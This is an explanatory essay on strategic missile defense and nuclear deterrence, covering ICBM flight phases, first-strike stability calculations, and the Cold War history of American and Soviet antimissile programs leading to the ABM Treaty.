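# Missile defense and the pursuit of invulnerability, from the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

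## What are strategic missile defenses, and how does nuclear deterrence work?

A strategic missile defense is a system meant to stop long-range nuclear missiles aimed at a country's homeland. The United States has worked on defenses against ballistic missiles since 1957 and has spent roughly $400 billion on them in 2020 dollars, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by an American Physical Society panel of physicists and engineers. The Soviet Union built a defensive system around Moscow, and both Russia and China have programs today. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new American system, which his administration now calls Golden Dome. It is to include interceptors in orbit.

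The United States and the Soviet Union were the two countries with the most to fear from long-range nuclear missiles, but in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 they agreed to deploy only limited defenses against them. This left most people in both countries exposed to attack for the thirty years the treaty lasted. To understand why two rivals that distrusted each other would sign it, it helps to know how the missiles fly, where countries keep them, and what a threat to retaliate requires.

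### The flight of an intercontinental missile

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket with a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. "Ballistic" means that it is powered only at the start of its flight. Once the motors stop, the payload coasts under gravity like a thrown stone. The payload is one or more warheads, each a nuclear weapon inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it from the heat of reentering the atmosphere. Wright (2026) estimates in *Space-based Missile Defense* that a flight of 10,000 kilometers takes about 35 minutes. Engineers divide the flight into three phases, and the defender's situation changes considerably from one to the next.

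The boost phase is the first part of flight, while the rocket motors burn. It lasts three to five minutes for current ICBMs, with American and Russian solid-fuel missiles at the short end. The missile is easiest to see in this phase because its exhaust plume is hot and bright, and infrared satellites detect a launch within about a minute. It is also a single large object still carrying all its warheads, so one hit can make them all fall short of their targets. The hit probably does not destroy the warheads, and Wright points out that they could still explode wherever they land. The American Physical Society panel calculates that an interceptor fired from land, sea or air must typically start within about 500 kilometers of the collision point, less than a minute after sensors pick up the launch. Few places on the ground are that close to a launch site deep inside a large country. Plans for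 boost-phase defense therefore tend to rely on space-based interceptors, which are satellites that leave their orbits to collide with a missile or warhead.

After the motors burn out, the missile releases its payload. If it carries several warheads, a small maneuvering stage called a bus usually releases them one at a time, changing course slightly in between. This has typically taken up to several minutes, but a missile with a single warhead can release it within seconds.

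The midcourse phase comes next and is the longest part of the flight, when warheads and decoys coast through space. It lasts 20 to 30 minutes for a missile flying from North Korea to the continental United States. Only gravity changes the warhead's course, so radars can predict its path, and the defender may have time for more than one shot. Each of today's American interceptors releases a "kill vehicle" that steers itself into the target and destroys it by the force of the collision rather than with an explosive.

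The defender, however, sees the warhead among spent rocket stages, scraps of insulation and other debris travelling with it. Because space has no air to slow light objects down, a balloon of metal-coated plastic keeps pace with a heavy warhead. Such a balloon can serve as a decoy, an object built to resemble a warhead on radar and infrared sensors. The attacker can also put the real warhead inside a balloon so that it resembles a decoy. A defender who cannot tell the objects apart has to shoot at all of them or guess which one contains the warhead.

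The terminal phase begins when the warhead reenters the atmosphere, at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and lasts less than a minute. Air drag strips away the light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors for this phase must be very fast and based close to whatever they protect. One site can cover a metropolitan area or a military base, so a country the size of the United States would need a great many sites.

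### Silos, mobile launchers and submarines

A defender can also try to destroy a missile before launch, and how easy that is depends on where the missile is kept. Missiles in silos, which are underground launch tubes hardened against blast, can be fired quickly, but silos cannot move and anyone with satellite pictures can find them. The United States has 450 silos for its Minuteman III missiles, according to the Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* (2026).

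Mobile launchers carry missiles on trucks or trains. They suit solid-fuel missiles best, since a liquid-fuel missile needs fueling before launch and cannot stay fueled for long. Submarines hide missiles under the ocean, where they are hardest for a rival to find. Bombers take longer to reach their targets and are exposed on their airfields until they take off. Because of this risk, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast in August 1978, the United States raised the alert at five bomber bases and then dispersed the planes.

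Acton (2013), who recounts that episode in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, observes that every nuclear-armed state has road-mobile missiles, missile submarines or both. These weapons are generally less accurate and carry less than missiles in silos. States presumably accept these drawbacks because mobile weapons are harder for a rival to locate and therefore to destroy.

The two largest arsenals mix these types in different proportions. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, and again in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate the long-range warheads that each country has on its missiles or stores at its bomber bases, ready for loading:

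| | On land-based missiles | On submarines | At bomber bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400 | 970 | 300 |
| Russia | 892 | 704 | 200 |

More than half of American warheads are on submarines, while about half of Russian warheads are on land. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes.

Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads carried on one missile that can each be sent to a different target. The Soviet SS-18, the largest ICBM of the 1980s, carried ten. MIRVs can allow an attacker to destroy more missiles than it uses. Suppose an attacker assigns two warheads to each silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses two missiles to eliminate one. With ten warheads per missile, one missile can eliminate five silos, and if each silo held a ten-warhead missile, the victim loses fifty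 warheads to the attacker's ten. Missiles with MIRVs in fixed silos are therefore both a threat and a tempting target. The 2010 American nuclear policy review favored cutting the country's ICBMs to one warhead each for this reason, and each Minuteman III now carries one.

### How deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening unbearable harm in return. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the attack to carry it out.

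A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. American officials examined a plan for one in the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a first strike. A country has this capability if, for instance, its submarines on patrol could still fire at the attacker's cities after all its missile silos and airfields had been destroyed.

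When both sides have that ability, the result is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. During the Cold War, each superpower deployed more than 10,000 strategic warheads, so even a first strike that somehow eliminated nine-tenths of them would have left the victim with more than a thousand. MAD in this sense describes what two arsenals can do to each other, whether or not either government likes the situation or plans around it.

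Many governments have wanted to escape their vulnerability to nuclear attack, or at least to have some protection if deterrence fails. Damage limitation means reducing the harm a nuclear war would do to one's own country by destroying enemy weapons before launch, intercepting them or sheltering people. *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes some American analysts' worry that the Soviet Union could combine missiles accurate enough to hit American silos with air defenses, civil defense and shelters for its leaders, which would reduce the damage from American retaliation. Attack and defense work together in such a strategy because every missile destroyed in its silo is one fewer to intercept.

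That link underlies the idea of crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Two countries that keep all their missiles on submarines neither can find would have crisis stability, since a first strike could not destroy the other side's missiles. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed the opposite case in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If one side's weapons can destroy the other's, striking first may bring a real advantage, and both sides know it. Each may then fear that the other is about to attack, and each knows the other has the same fear. In a bad enough crisis, a leader who never wanted a war might decide that waiting is more dangerous than attacking.

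Arms race stability applies the same concern to a longer timescale. It exists when neither side feels pressed to add weapons because of what the other builds. Such stability was lacking in 1962. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a small long-range force until he learned of the American first-strike plan from the previous summer. The news seems to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba and authorize a large build-up at home.

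Acton treats the two conditions as one phenomenon and sorts a frightened government's options by how long they take. It can fire its weapons within minutes or hours. Within hours or days, it can raise its alert level and scatter its mobile forces, which makes them safer but may look like preparation for an attack. It can move existing weapons closer to the enemy over months, as Khrushchev did, and build new ones over years.

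The idea has had critics since it was named. Stephen Prowse and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter objected in 1988 that it treats fear of attack as the main reason countries attack, when wars usually have political causes. Acton agrees about the causes but denies that Schelling's followers ever thought otherwise. They claim only that once a quarrel has become severe, for whatever reason, it is better if nobody feels pushed to fire first. He also concedes that Cold War analysts relied too heavily on what they could count, such as silo hardness and missile accuracy, and neglected panic, bad advice and misread signals. Unstable arms races are also not always bad for both countries. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the United States might choose to start one if it were sure of winning at an acceptable cost.

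Crisis stability and arms race stability together are usually called strategic stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, says this concept arguably supplied the intellectual framework for the 1972 agreements.

### Different targets, different attacks

Missile defenses can protect cities or a whole country (area defense) or a small target such as a missile silo (point defense). Midcourse interceptors suit area defense because they can intercept a warhead far from where it would land, while terminal interceptors suit point defense.

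Defending silos and defending cities also call for different standards of success. A defense that stops eight of every ten attacking warheads has a leakage, the share that gets through, of 20 percent. If an enemy fires one warhead at each of a hundred silos, about eighty missiles survive to retaliate, and the defense has succeeded. If the enemy fires at a hundred cities instead, about twenty are hit, and the American Physical Society panel estimates that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. A commander defending silos can also abandon some and concentrate the interceptors on the rest, because it matters little which missiles survive, but no government could openly do that with its cities.

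The difference between defending silos and defending cities is even larger for a rival. Defending silos protects a country's own ability to retaliate, while defending cities reduces the damage that the rival's retaliation could do.

The size of the attack matters as much as the target. The only system now defending the continental United States against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California. It is meant to stop a "limited" attack: a small number of fairly simple missiles from a country such as North Korea, or an accidental launch of one or a few missiles by Russia or China. To improve the odds, operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so the 44 could engage about ten objects. North Korea probably has more than a dozen liquid-fuel ICBMs that could reach at least part of the United States, and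 some newer solid-fuel ones. Russia has nearly 1,600 warheads on its long-range missiles, not counting decoys.

Battlefield and regional defenses differ from strategic defenses, although their names can cause confusion. Trump's 2025 order was titled "The Iron Dome for America", after an Israeli system that intercepts simple rockets. Those rockets fly up to about 70 kilometers at around one kilometer per second, with warheads equal to some 10 kilograms of TNT. An ICBM warhead travels more than a hundred times as far at over seven times the speed, and its explosion can be a million times as powerful. Iron Dome also works inside the atmosphere, where balloon decoys are useless.

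The standard for success differs accordingly. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, roughly half failed on their own, and Israeli and American defenses seem to have stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. The missiles that got through carried conventional explosives and did little damage, mostly at air bases. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads and been aimed at cities, the same rates of failure and interception would have meant a catastrophe.

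The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, likewise separates the two groups, placing GMD under homeland defense and the Navy's Aegis system under regional defense. But the two can overlap. In 2020 the US Missile Defense Agency proposed using Aegis, and perhaps an upgraded version of the Army's THAAD system, to intercept ICBM warheads that GMD had missed.

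## Why might a shield make nuclear war more likely?

A rival may have reason to object to interceptors even though they cannot destroy a city. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, a former research chief at the Pentagon, gave an early explanation in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964). They named a successful antimissile defense as one thing that could upset the nuclear standoff. If only one power had an airtight shield, its rival could no longer retaliate, and nothing would deter the shielded power from attacking.

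Neither man expected anyone to build an airtight shield. The version of the argument that later shaped American policy applies to shields that let some missiles through. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara presented it to the public in 1967. Keith Payne (2021), a strategist and longtime critic of this thinking, calls it the Cold War "stability paradigm". He notes that for much of that period American officials openly described their country's vulnerability to Soviet retaliation as stabilizing.

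The argument starts from deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. A leaky shield does little against a full attack, but it may stop much of the retaliation from a force weakened by a first strike. The rival cannot verify that the shield's owner does not plan to strike first, so it prepares for that possibility. It adds warheads, arranges to launch them sooner or, at worst, considers attacking before the shield is ready.

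### One shield, two attacks

Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each. A can destroy 900 of B's warheads in a first strike and has a shield that can stop 80. B has no shield and no way to destroy A's weapons before launch.

If B attacks first, it fires all 1,000 warheads, A's shield stops 80 and 920 arrive. If A attacks first, B retaliates with the 100 it has left, the shield stops 80 and 20 arrive. The shield therefore stops 8 percent of the warheads fired in the first case and 80 percent in the second.

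The real contrast is probably sharper, because the first few dozen warheads would fall on the largest cities and later ones on what remained. A country hit by 920 warheads would hardly be better off than one hit by 1,000. Wiesner and York noted that shooting down about 10 percent of the attackers was enough in the Battle of Britain, because at that rate a bomber and its crew delivered only about ten loads on average. A nuclear attacker with ten missiles for every important target can lose 90 percent of them and still hit every target.

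A's attack on B's missiles causes most of the fall in B's retaliation, cutting it from 1,000 warheads to 100. The shield then cuts it to 20. If B kept 900 warheads on submarines that A could not find, A's first strike would destroy only 100, and the shield would reduce the retaliation from 900 to 820. Whether the 80 interceptors are alarming or nearly irrelevant therefore depends on how B bases its missiles.

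### An index of first-strike stability

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at the research institute RAND, tried to measure the incentive to strike first. In his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008), he describes a "nagging concern" about the usual account of deterrence, which compares what a country would lose by starting a nuclear war with what it would lose by staying at peace. Like Schelling, he thought that a leader in a crisis might instead compare striking first with waiting. He calculated the expected loss from waiting by multiplying the loss from going second by the chance that the other side attacks.

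Kent and his colleague David Thaler set out the resulting index in RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989). The cost of a nuclear war to one side is

cost = own damage + λ × (1 − enemy damage)

Damage is the destroyed share of what a country values, such as its people and industry. The second term counts the harm a country fails to inflict on its enemy. Kent assumed that leaders care much less about this than about their own losses, and set λ at 0.3. If each side loses 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

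For each side, Kent divided the cost of going first by the cost of going second, and then multiplied the two ratios:

index = (A's cost first ÷ A's cost second) × (B's cost first ÷ B's cost second)

An index of 1 means that neither side gains by striking first. The index falls toward 0 as a first strike offers more protection. In Kent's terms, if A's ratio is 0.3, striking first looks better to A than waiting once A puts the chance of an attack by B above 30 percent.

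Applying the index to A and B requires an estimate of the damage that a given number of warheads would do. Kent's was that 2,000 would destroy about 80 percent of what the United States valued, with diminishing returns. A simple curve with that property has every 2,000 warheads destroying 80 percent of whatever still stands. On this curve, 1,000 warheads destroy 55 percent, 920 destroy 52 percent, 100 destroy 8 percent and 20 destroy about 2 percent. Suppose also that A attacks B's missiles with weapons outside its 1,000, so that 1,000 warheads fall on B's cities and industry whoever starts the war. The costs are then:

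| | A goes first | A goes second | B goes first | B goes second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| A's shield stops 80 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

Without a shield, A's leaders would prefer striking first to waiting if they put the chance of an attack by B above 31 percent. The shield lowers that threshold to 23 percent. B's own threshold falls only from 83 to 82 percent, because B suffers the same damage either way and gains only the chance to do more harm to A. On these numbers, the shield mainly gives A more reason to strike first, and B becomes dangerous because it knows this. If B had its 900 warheads on submarines, the index would be 0.93 without the shield and 0.92 with it.

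Different assumptions would give different figures, and Kent used the index to compare forces, not to measure how safe the world was. The index also leaves out stress, bad information and misreadings of the enemy, which he thought nobody could quantify. But the importance of basing in the example matches the RAND results. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) found that the types of weapons and their readiness mattered more than their number, and that cutting arsenals could even make a first strike more attractive.

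### While the shield is going up

A builder of missile defenses does not stay at 80 interceptors if the aim is to protect the country. The same calculation for larger shields gives this:

| Warheads A's shield can stop | Arriving if B attacks first | Arriving if B retaliates | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 920 | 20 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.25 |
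| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The index is lowest when the shield is just large enough to stop B's retaliation after a first strike by A. Beyond that point, additional interceptors help A only if B strikes first, so A has less and less reason to strike first itself. With 1,000 interceptors, A is safe whichever side starts the war.

Kent found the same dip when he studied the superpowers. He distinguished "assured survival", when a shield can stop everything the enemy has, from "conditional survival", when it can stop only what the enemy would have left after being hit. A country with conditional survival is safe from missiles only if it strikes first.

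Equal shields could put only one side in that position. In one of Kent's illustrations, each superpower can stop 3,800 warheads. The United States has 5,000 warheads on missiles, 3,000 of them on submarines at sea, and the Soviet Union has 7,000, mostly in silos. If the Americans strike first, the Soviet shield stops all 1,500 of the American warheads able to attack silos. The Soviet Union then retaliates with all 7,000 of its warheads, and 3,200 get through. If the Soviets strike first, they send 5,000 warheads against American silos and 1,200 get through, leaving the Americans with 3,800 warheads, all of which the Soviet shield can stop.

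Using estimates of the forces of about 1989, Kent and Thaler found a "sinkhole" of instability where the American shield could stop roughly 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet shield 2,000 to 5,000. Kent showed the chart to a senior official of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. The official said, "This is where we want to be," and pointed near the middle, where stability was lowest.

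In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded that nationwide defenses built in competition with the other side's missiles would generally erode first-strike stability. Kent thought the two countries could still reach a world in which both were safe if both kept their forces hard to destroy and had strong bomber forces, which could retaliate when missiles no longer got through. To keep the Soviet Union out of conditional survival during the transition, the United States would have had to build its shield nearly twice as fast as the Soviet Union built its own. It is hard to imagine the Soviet government accepting that.

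A high score on the index can also mislead. When A can stop all 1,000 warheads and B can stop none, the index is 1.00, but it measures only whether B would do equally badly by going first or second. B is still in the position that Wiesner and York feared, because A could threaten or attack it without risking nuclear retaliation. B would presumably spend the following years trying to escape that position. Kent judged that first-strike stability and arms race stability were possible together only if both sides were exposed or both were protected.

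The political scientist Charles Glaser doubted even the second of these. In "Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad" (1984), he argued that a world of two perfect shields would be very sensitive to small improvements in offense. Ten more warheads matter little to a country that already faces thousands, but they could destroy ten cities in a country that had believed itself safe. Glaser also expected that two governments with no fear of nuclear retaliation would be more willing to fight a conventional war.

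At its most dramatic, the danger is that an adversary attacks to prevent the shield's completion. Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear deterrence, worried about this. In *Missile Defense Reimagined*, Deaile (2026) applies his reasoning to Golden Dome, arguing that an adversary might conclude that a first strike was its only chance to beat the defenses before they matured. But in *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity with China and Russia?*, Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton of the Center for Strategic and International Studies find it hard to imagine China or Russia launching a massive first strike over a decision to build the shield.

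In ordinary times, B would surely not attack A while A was still building its shield. If it did, 1,000 warheads would fall on B, and B's leaders would have to prefer that to living beside a protected rival. No country attacked the Soviet Union when it put interceptors around Moscow, though that system was too small to be much of a test. An attack is more plausible if a severe crisis over something else occurs during the years of construction. B's leaders might then already expect war, and know that each month of delay weakened the retaliation they could threaten.

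### How many warheads are enough to deter?

Many strategists reject the idea that a government would start a nuclear war because it expected "only" twenty warheads in return. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder, and that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history. The American Physical Society panel estimated a million deaths from one warhead over a major city, so twenty could kill as many as twenty million Americans.

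A's leaders could not count on only 20 warheads getting through, either. They would be relying on a first strike and a shield that had never been tested in a real war, and modest errors would add up quickly. If the strike destroyed 850 of B's warheads instead of 900, B would have 150 left and 70 would arrive, more than three times as many as planned.

Bundy's point seems to refute decisively the idea that a leaky shield would lead a government to launch a surprise attack in peacetime. It is weaker against Kent's case, in which A's leaders believe war is coming anyway and compare 20 warheads with 920. It also gives B little comfort, because B's government has to decide how much to risk on the good sense of A's. Albert Wohlstetter had warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence "is not automatic" and that Americans underestimated how hard it would be to maintain, and Soviet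 planners had good reason to think the same.

The claim that a few warheads deter is also an argument against building the shield to gain power over a rival. If A's leaders fear 20 warheads as much as 100, the shield gives them no more freedom of action. Most of the danger that it will make war more likely then disappears, but so does the strategic advantage that some of its advocates hope for. It may still save lives in a war.

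### What rivals do about it

Wiesner and York wrote that military planners on each side must allow for the possibility that the other will attack first, whatever anyone thinks of its character. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) traces this kind of caution to the lack of any authority above states that can make and enforce laws. Even countries content with the status quo may fail to cooperate, because cooperating is disastrous if the other side does not. The "security dilemma" is that steps one state takes to make itself safer often make others less safe.

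The dilemma is milder when weapons that protect can be told apart from weapons that threaten. With nuclear weapons, this is hard to do. A submarine missile too inaccurate to hit a silo can kill millions of people, but it doesn't protect a country that strikes first from retaliation. A shield over that country's cities may protect it a great deal, though the shield itself kills nobody. Wiesner and York thought planners would see even a massive program of civilian fallout shelters as a sign of a coming first strike.

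Suppose B wants to restore its ability to deliver 100 warheads in retaliation, as it could before A built its shield. If it has submarines that A cannot find, it needs 80 more warheads on them. If it can only build more silos, and A can still destroy nine-tenths of the warheads in them, B needs 800 more warheads for 80 more to survive. A then faces 1,720 arriving warheads if B attacks first, up from 1,000 before it had a shield. Kent's work supports the view that adding warheads need not reduce first-strike stability if they are on survivable launchers, whatever the effect on relations between the two governments.

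A cheaper option is for B to launch sooner. If B fires when its sensors report an attack, before A's warheads land, all 1,000 are available and 920 arrive. This cancels the shield almost completely, but B's leaders would have only minutes to judge whether the warning was real, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Such a war would require less malice or bad judgment from either side than the other wars a shield might cause.

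Rivals may react even to a shield that would not work, because they have to decide on their own forces years before anyone knows how well it performs, and they would rather build too many missiles than too few. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had helped develop American nuclear weapons, argued in *Scientific American* in 1968 that decoys and other cheap devices could defeat the light American system then planned. They still opposed building it, partly because they expected it to intensify the arms race. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) thought Reagan's program was unlikely ever to protect the whole country but likely to bring a major expansion of the arms race.

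That response was cheaper than the defense, at least in the 1960s. In a 1964 study for the Pentagon, Kent found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American investment in limiting damage by enlarging its attack, and that this would cost less than the American investment. Wiesner and York added that research on defenses had proved to be the best way to encourage the invention of devices to defeat them.

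Swope and Dalton dispute this reasoning. They argue that "strategic stability" and "arms race" have no agreed definitions, and that theories of stability assume every side wants some kind of balance. They see no sign that China or Russia wants one, since both have been expanding their forces for their own purposes. They accept that the two countries may develop weapons to counter an American shield, but answer that rivals are also looking for ways to defeat stealth aircraft, and that nobody proposes giving those up.

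The comparison with stealth aircraft overlooks what B fears losing. Being unable to track a rival's bombers is a serious military problem, but a country that cannot retaliate has lost its protection against nuclear attack. An ambitious government would want to keep its deterrent as much as a contented one would. Still, some governments would build more missiles whatever the other side did, so not every new missile is a response to interceptors. Nor is every buildup foolish or dangerous. Glaser acknowledges in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that arming is sometimes the best way for a state to protect itself.

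### The case for defending people

The oldest objection to the stability argument is moral. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, who popularized the acronym MAD to ridicule mutual assured destruction, argued that a government should care more about keeping its own citizens alive than about being able to kill the enemy's. He thought it bizarre to leave people exposed on purpose. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin took a similar position in 1967, when he asked whether a country did more for peace by relying on offensive or defensive systems.

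Brennan's side of the argument had no natural political camp. Wildavsky (1969) observed in *The Politics of ABM* that most supporters of missile defense had believed in nuclear deterrence until the dispute led them to challenge it, while opponents on the left, who used to doubt the doctrine, had become devoted to it.

One reply to Brennan is that nobody chose vulnerability. Two countries built weapons against which they had no defense, and as Bethe and colleagues pointed out, the resulting vulnerability was not the product of careful military planning. On this view, a shield that provokes an equal increase in attacking warheads saves nobody, so a moral preference for defense is no reason to build one. This argument depends on costs and technology, and it would fail if interceptors became much cheaper than the missiles they stop.

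Apart from small attacks, the shield in the example of A and B helps A's citizens most in a war that their own government starts. It saves few people from B's full attack, because 920 warheads destroy nearly as much as 1,000, but it might save tens of millions from B's retaliation after A strikes first.

Some strategists have accepted this and openly argued for damage limitation. In "Victory Is Possible" (1980), Colin Gray and Keith Payne proposed combining strikes on Soviet forces with civil defense and missile defense, which they thought might hold American deaths to about 20 million. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe, and they argued that this promise would be more believable if the country expected to survive the war that followed.

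Kent disagreed with such advocates about defenses but conceded that they had identified a real conflict. Any success in limiting damage by striking first lowers first-strike stability. He also acknowledged that protecting allies depends on the enemy's fear that a war might escalate out of control, and that first-strike stability somewhat reduces this fear. A government can reasonably decide that its allies are worth the added risk, but it cannot expect its rival to find the same capability reassuring.

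Others argue that defenses prevent first strikes by making them harder to plan. An attacker facing a shield does not know which of its warheads will get through, so it cannot be confident of disarming its opponent. The Heritage Foundation's *Basing Deterrence on Strategic Defense*, a Cold War paper, called the absence of defenses the root of crisis instability. It argued that when both sides have only offensive weapons, each has to consider launching quickly to save its own forces.

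Kent's illustration of the equal shields partly supports this, since the Soviet shield stopped the entire American attack on Soviet silos. But the American shield did not stop the entire Soviet attack, and the Soviet shield then blocked what remained of the American retaliation. A nationwide shield protects missiles, which discourages the other side from striking first, but it also protects cities, which makes striking first less dangerous for the shield's owner. Uncertainty about the shield may make A hesitate to strike, but it also leaves B unsure how much of its retaliation would arrive, and B can best resolve that doubt by adding warheads or launching faster.

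### Small attacks and missile silos

The case for defense is easiest to make when the attack is small. If B launches a single missile by accident, A's shield of 80 may save a city, while retaliation would help no one. The same holds for a launch by a rebellious officer or by a third country with a handful of missiles. Kent and Thaler allowed that some level of defense might handle such attacks without undermining first-strike stability, but they judged that the first phase of the American deployment then planned would exceed that level. Deaile also accepts limited protection against small nuclear states but warns against a shield meant to neutralize Russia or China.

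Whether a shield is small enough not to threaten a rival depends on how many warheads the rival expects to have left after a first strike, and its total arsenal is a poor guide to that number. Eighty interceptors could stop most of the 100 warheads B would have left, even though B started with 1,000. A shield built against one weak country may also seem threatening to another country with a small or vulnerable force. If that country responds by preparing to launch on warning, the shield may raise the chance of the kind of accidental launch it was built to stop.

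Defending missile silos avoids much of this trouble. Suppose B installs short-range interceptors that save 200 of the 900 warheads A could otherwise destroy. B now has 300 left after a first strike, and 220 get past A's shield instead of 20. The index rises from 0.19 to 0.39. A's leaders would have to put the chance of an attack by B above 45 percent, up from 23 percent, before a first strike looked less harmful than waiting. B's interceptors don't protect its cities, so A's ability to retaliate is unchanged.

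Some prominent opponents of city defense accepted silo defense for this reason. According to Time's *The ABM*, Bethe told a Senate subcommittee that he accepted using Sprint, a short-range interceptor, to protect American Minuteman silos. He objected to Spartan, the long-range interceptor meant to work in space, where it would have to tell warheads from decoys.

Defending missile silos can also alarm a rival, because the missiles saved may be accurate ones with many warheads, which the rival fears as first-strike weapons. The rival may also wonder whether the radars and factories built for silo defense could later support a shield over cities. Limits on the number and location of interceptors would partly ease that doubt. Brodie thought that hardening silos and dispersing bombers gave more protection for the money than interceptors did.

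## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit missile defenses in 1972?

In the fifteen years before the treaty, American officials proposed missile defenses first to protect cities from a Soviet attack, then to protect them from a Chinese attack, and finally to protect missile silos. They changed the purpose mostly because decoys cost much less than interceptors. The Soviet Union began building missile defenses around Moscow and then cut back its plans. By 1972 neither country could stop a serious attack by the other, but each had reason to worry about what the other might build next.

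### Nike Zeus and Nike-X

The US Army began developing Nike Zeus, its first interceptor against long-range missiles, in fiscal year 1955. The project moved slowly until October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite and alarmed Congress. By 1959 the Army wanted 120 batteries, typically with 50 interceptors each, for $13 billion to $14 billion. President Dwight Eisenhower refused to start production before further tests.

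The late-1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* describes two serious faults in Zeus. The missile was slow, so crews would have had to fire it well before the warhead reached the atmosphere, while decoys were still flying alongside. The system's radars also had to turn mechanically from one object to the next, so an attacker could overwhelm them by sending many warheads at once.

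Engineers designed Nike-X in the early 1960s to fix both faults. Its Sprint interceptor could climb 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so crews could wait to launch until the air had slowed the lighter decoys. Its phased-array radars steered their beams electronically instead of rotating, so they could track far more objects. But a Sprint battery protected only the area within about 25 miles. An attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside that area and let the wind carry fallout over the city. In 1965 the Pentagon therefore added Spartan, a long-range interceptor that would destroy warheads in space with X-rays from its own nuclear explosion. About a dozen Spartan batteries could partly protect the whole country, but decoys were a problem again because space has no air to slow them.

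McNamara also worried about "blackout", in which a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere can hide incoming warheads from radar. An attacker might set off a few warheads early to cause it, and nobody knew how many it would take.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, wanted to deploy Nike-X anyway. They proposed Spartans for the whole country and Sprints around 25 cities. McNamara compared this plan with a larger one for 50 cities and estimated how many Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first in 1976:

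| | No Nike-X | Sprints at 25 cities | Sprints at 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | none | $10 billion | $19 billion |
| Deaths if the Soviet Union does not respond | 100 million | 15 million | 10 million |
| Deaths if it adds missiles | not applicable | 90 million | 75 million |

In the last row, the Soviet Union responds to the smaller shield by adding 200 mobile missiles and to the larger one by adding 650. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that a full system might save 50 million to 80 million lives, according to Time. McNamara's estimates of lives saved are even higher if the Soviet Union does nothing, so the two men disagreed at least as much about how the Soviet Union would respond as about technology.

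McNamara also estimated the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much the defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends on offense. The ratio depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten. If 22 million were enough, the United States would have to spend four dollars for each Soviet dollar. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend more than the United States. McNamara still opposed the shield, because he was virtually certain that the Soviet government would spend whatever it took to keep its deterrent.

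### The Moscow system and American MIRVs

At a budget meeting with President Lyndon Johnson in late 1966, Wheeler argued for deployment partly because the Soviet Union was deploying its own missile defense, according to the Office of the Historian's *Draft Notes of Meeting*. American intelligence had found six complexes under construction around Moscow, each with 16 launchers for a large interceptor that NATO called Galosh.

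The Soviet system was much like the Zeus system that Eisenhower had refused to build. Its local radars turned mechanically, and each interceptor and launcher cost at least $15 million. American analysts expected the system to do well against a small attack by the missiles of the day and to fail against a heavy one. They were less sure about a second set of sites in the northwest of the country, the "Tallinn" system. Some thought, correctly, that it was for shooting down bombers, while others suspected that it could also stop missiles.

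McNamara planned for a "greater-than-expected" threat in which the Soviet Union would have 7,200 interceptors by 1974. As a hedge, he supported two new missiles with MIRVs, the three-warhead Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon. MIRVs are a cheap way to overload a defense, because an interceptor that destroys one warhead in space does not stop the others. The reason McNamara gave the president for MIRVs was fear of Soviet defenses, but it was probably not the only one, since they also appealed to military planners who wanted to strike more targets without buying more missiles.

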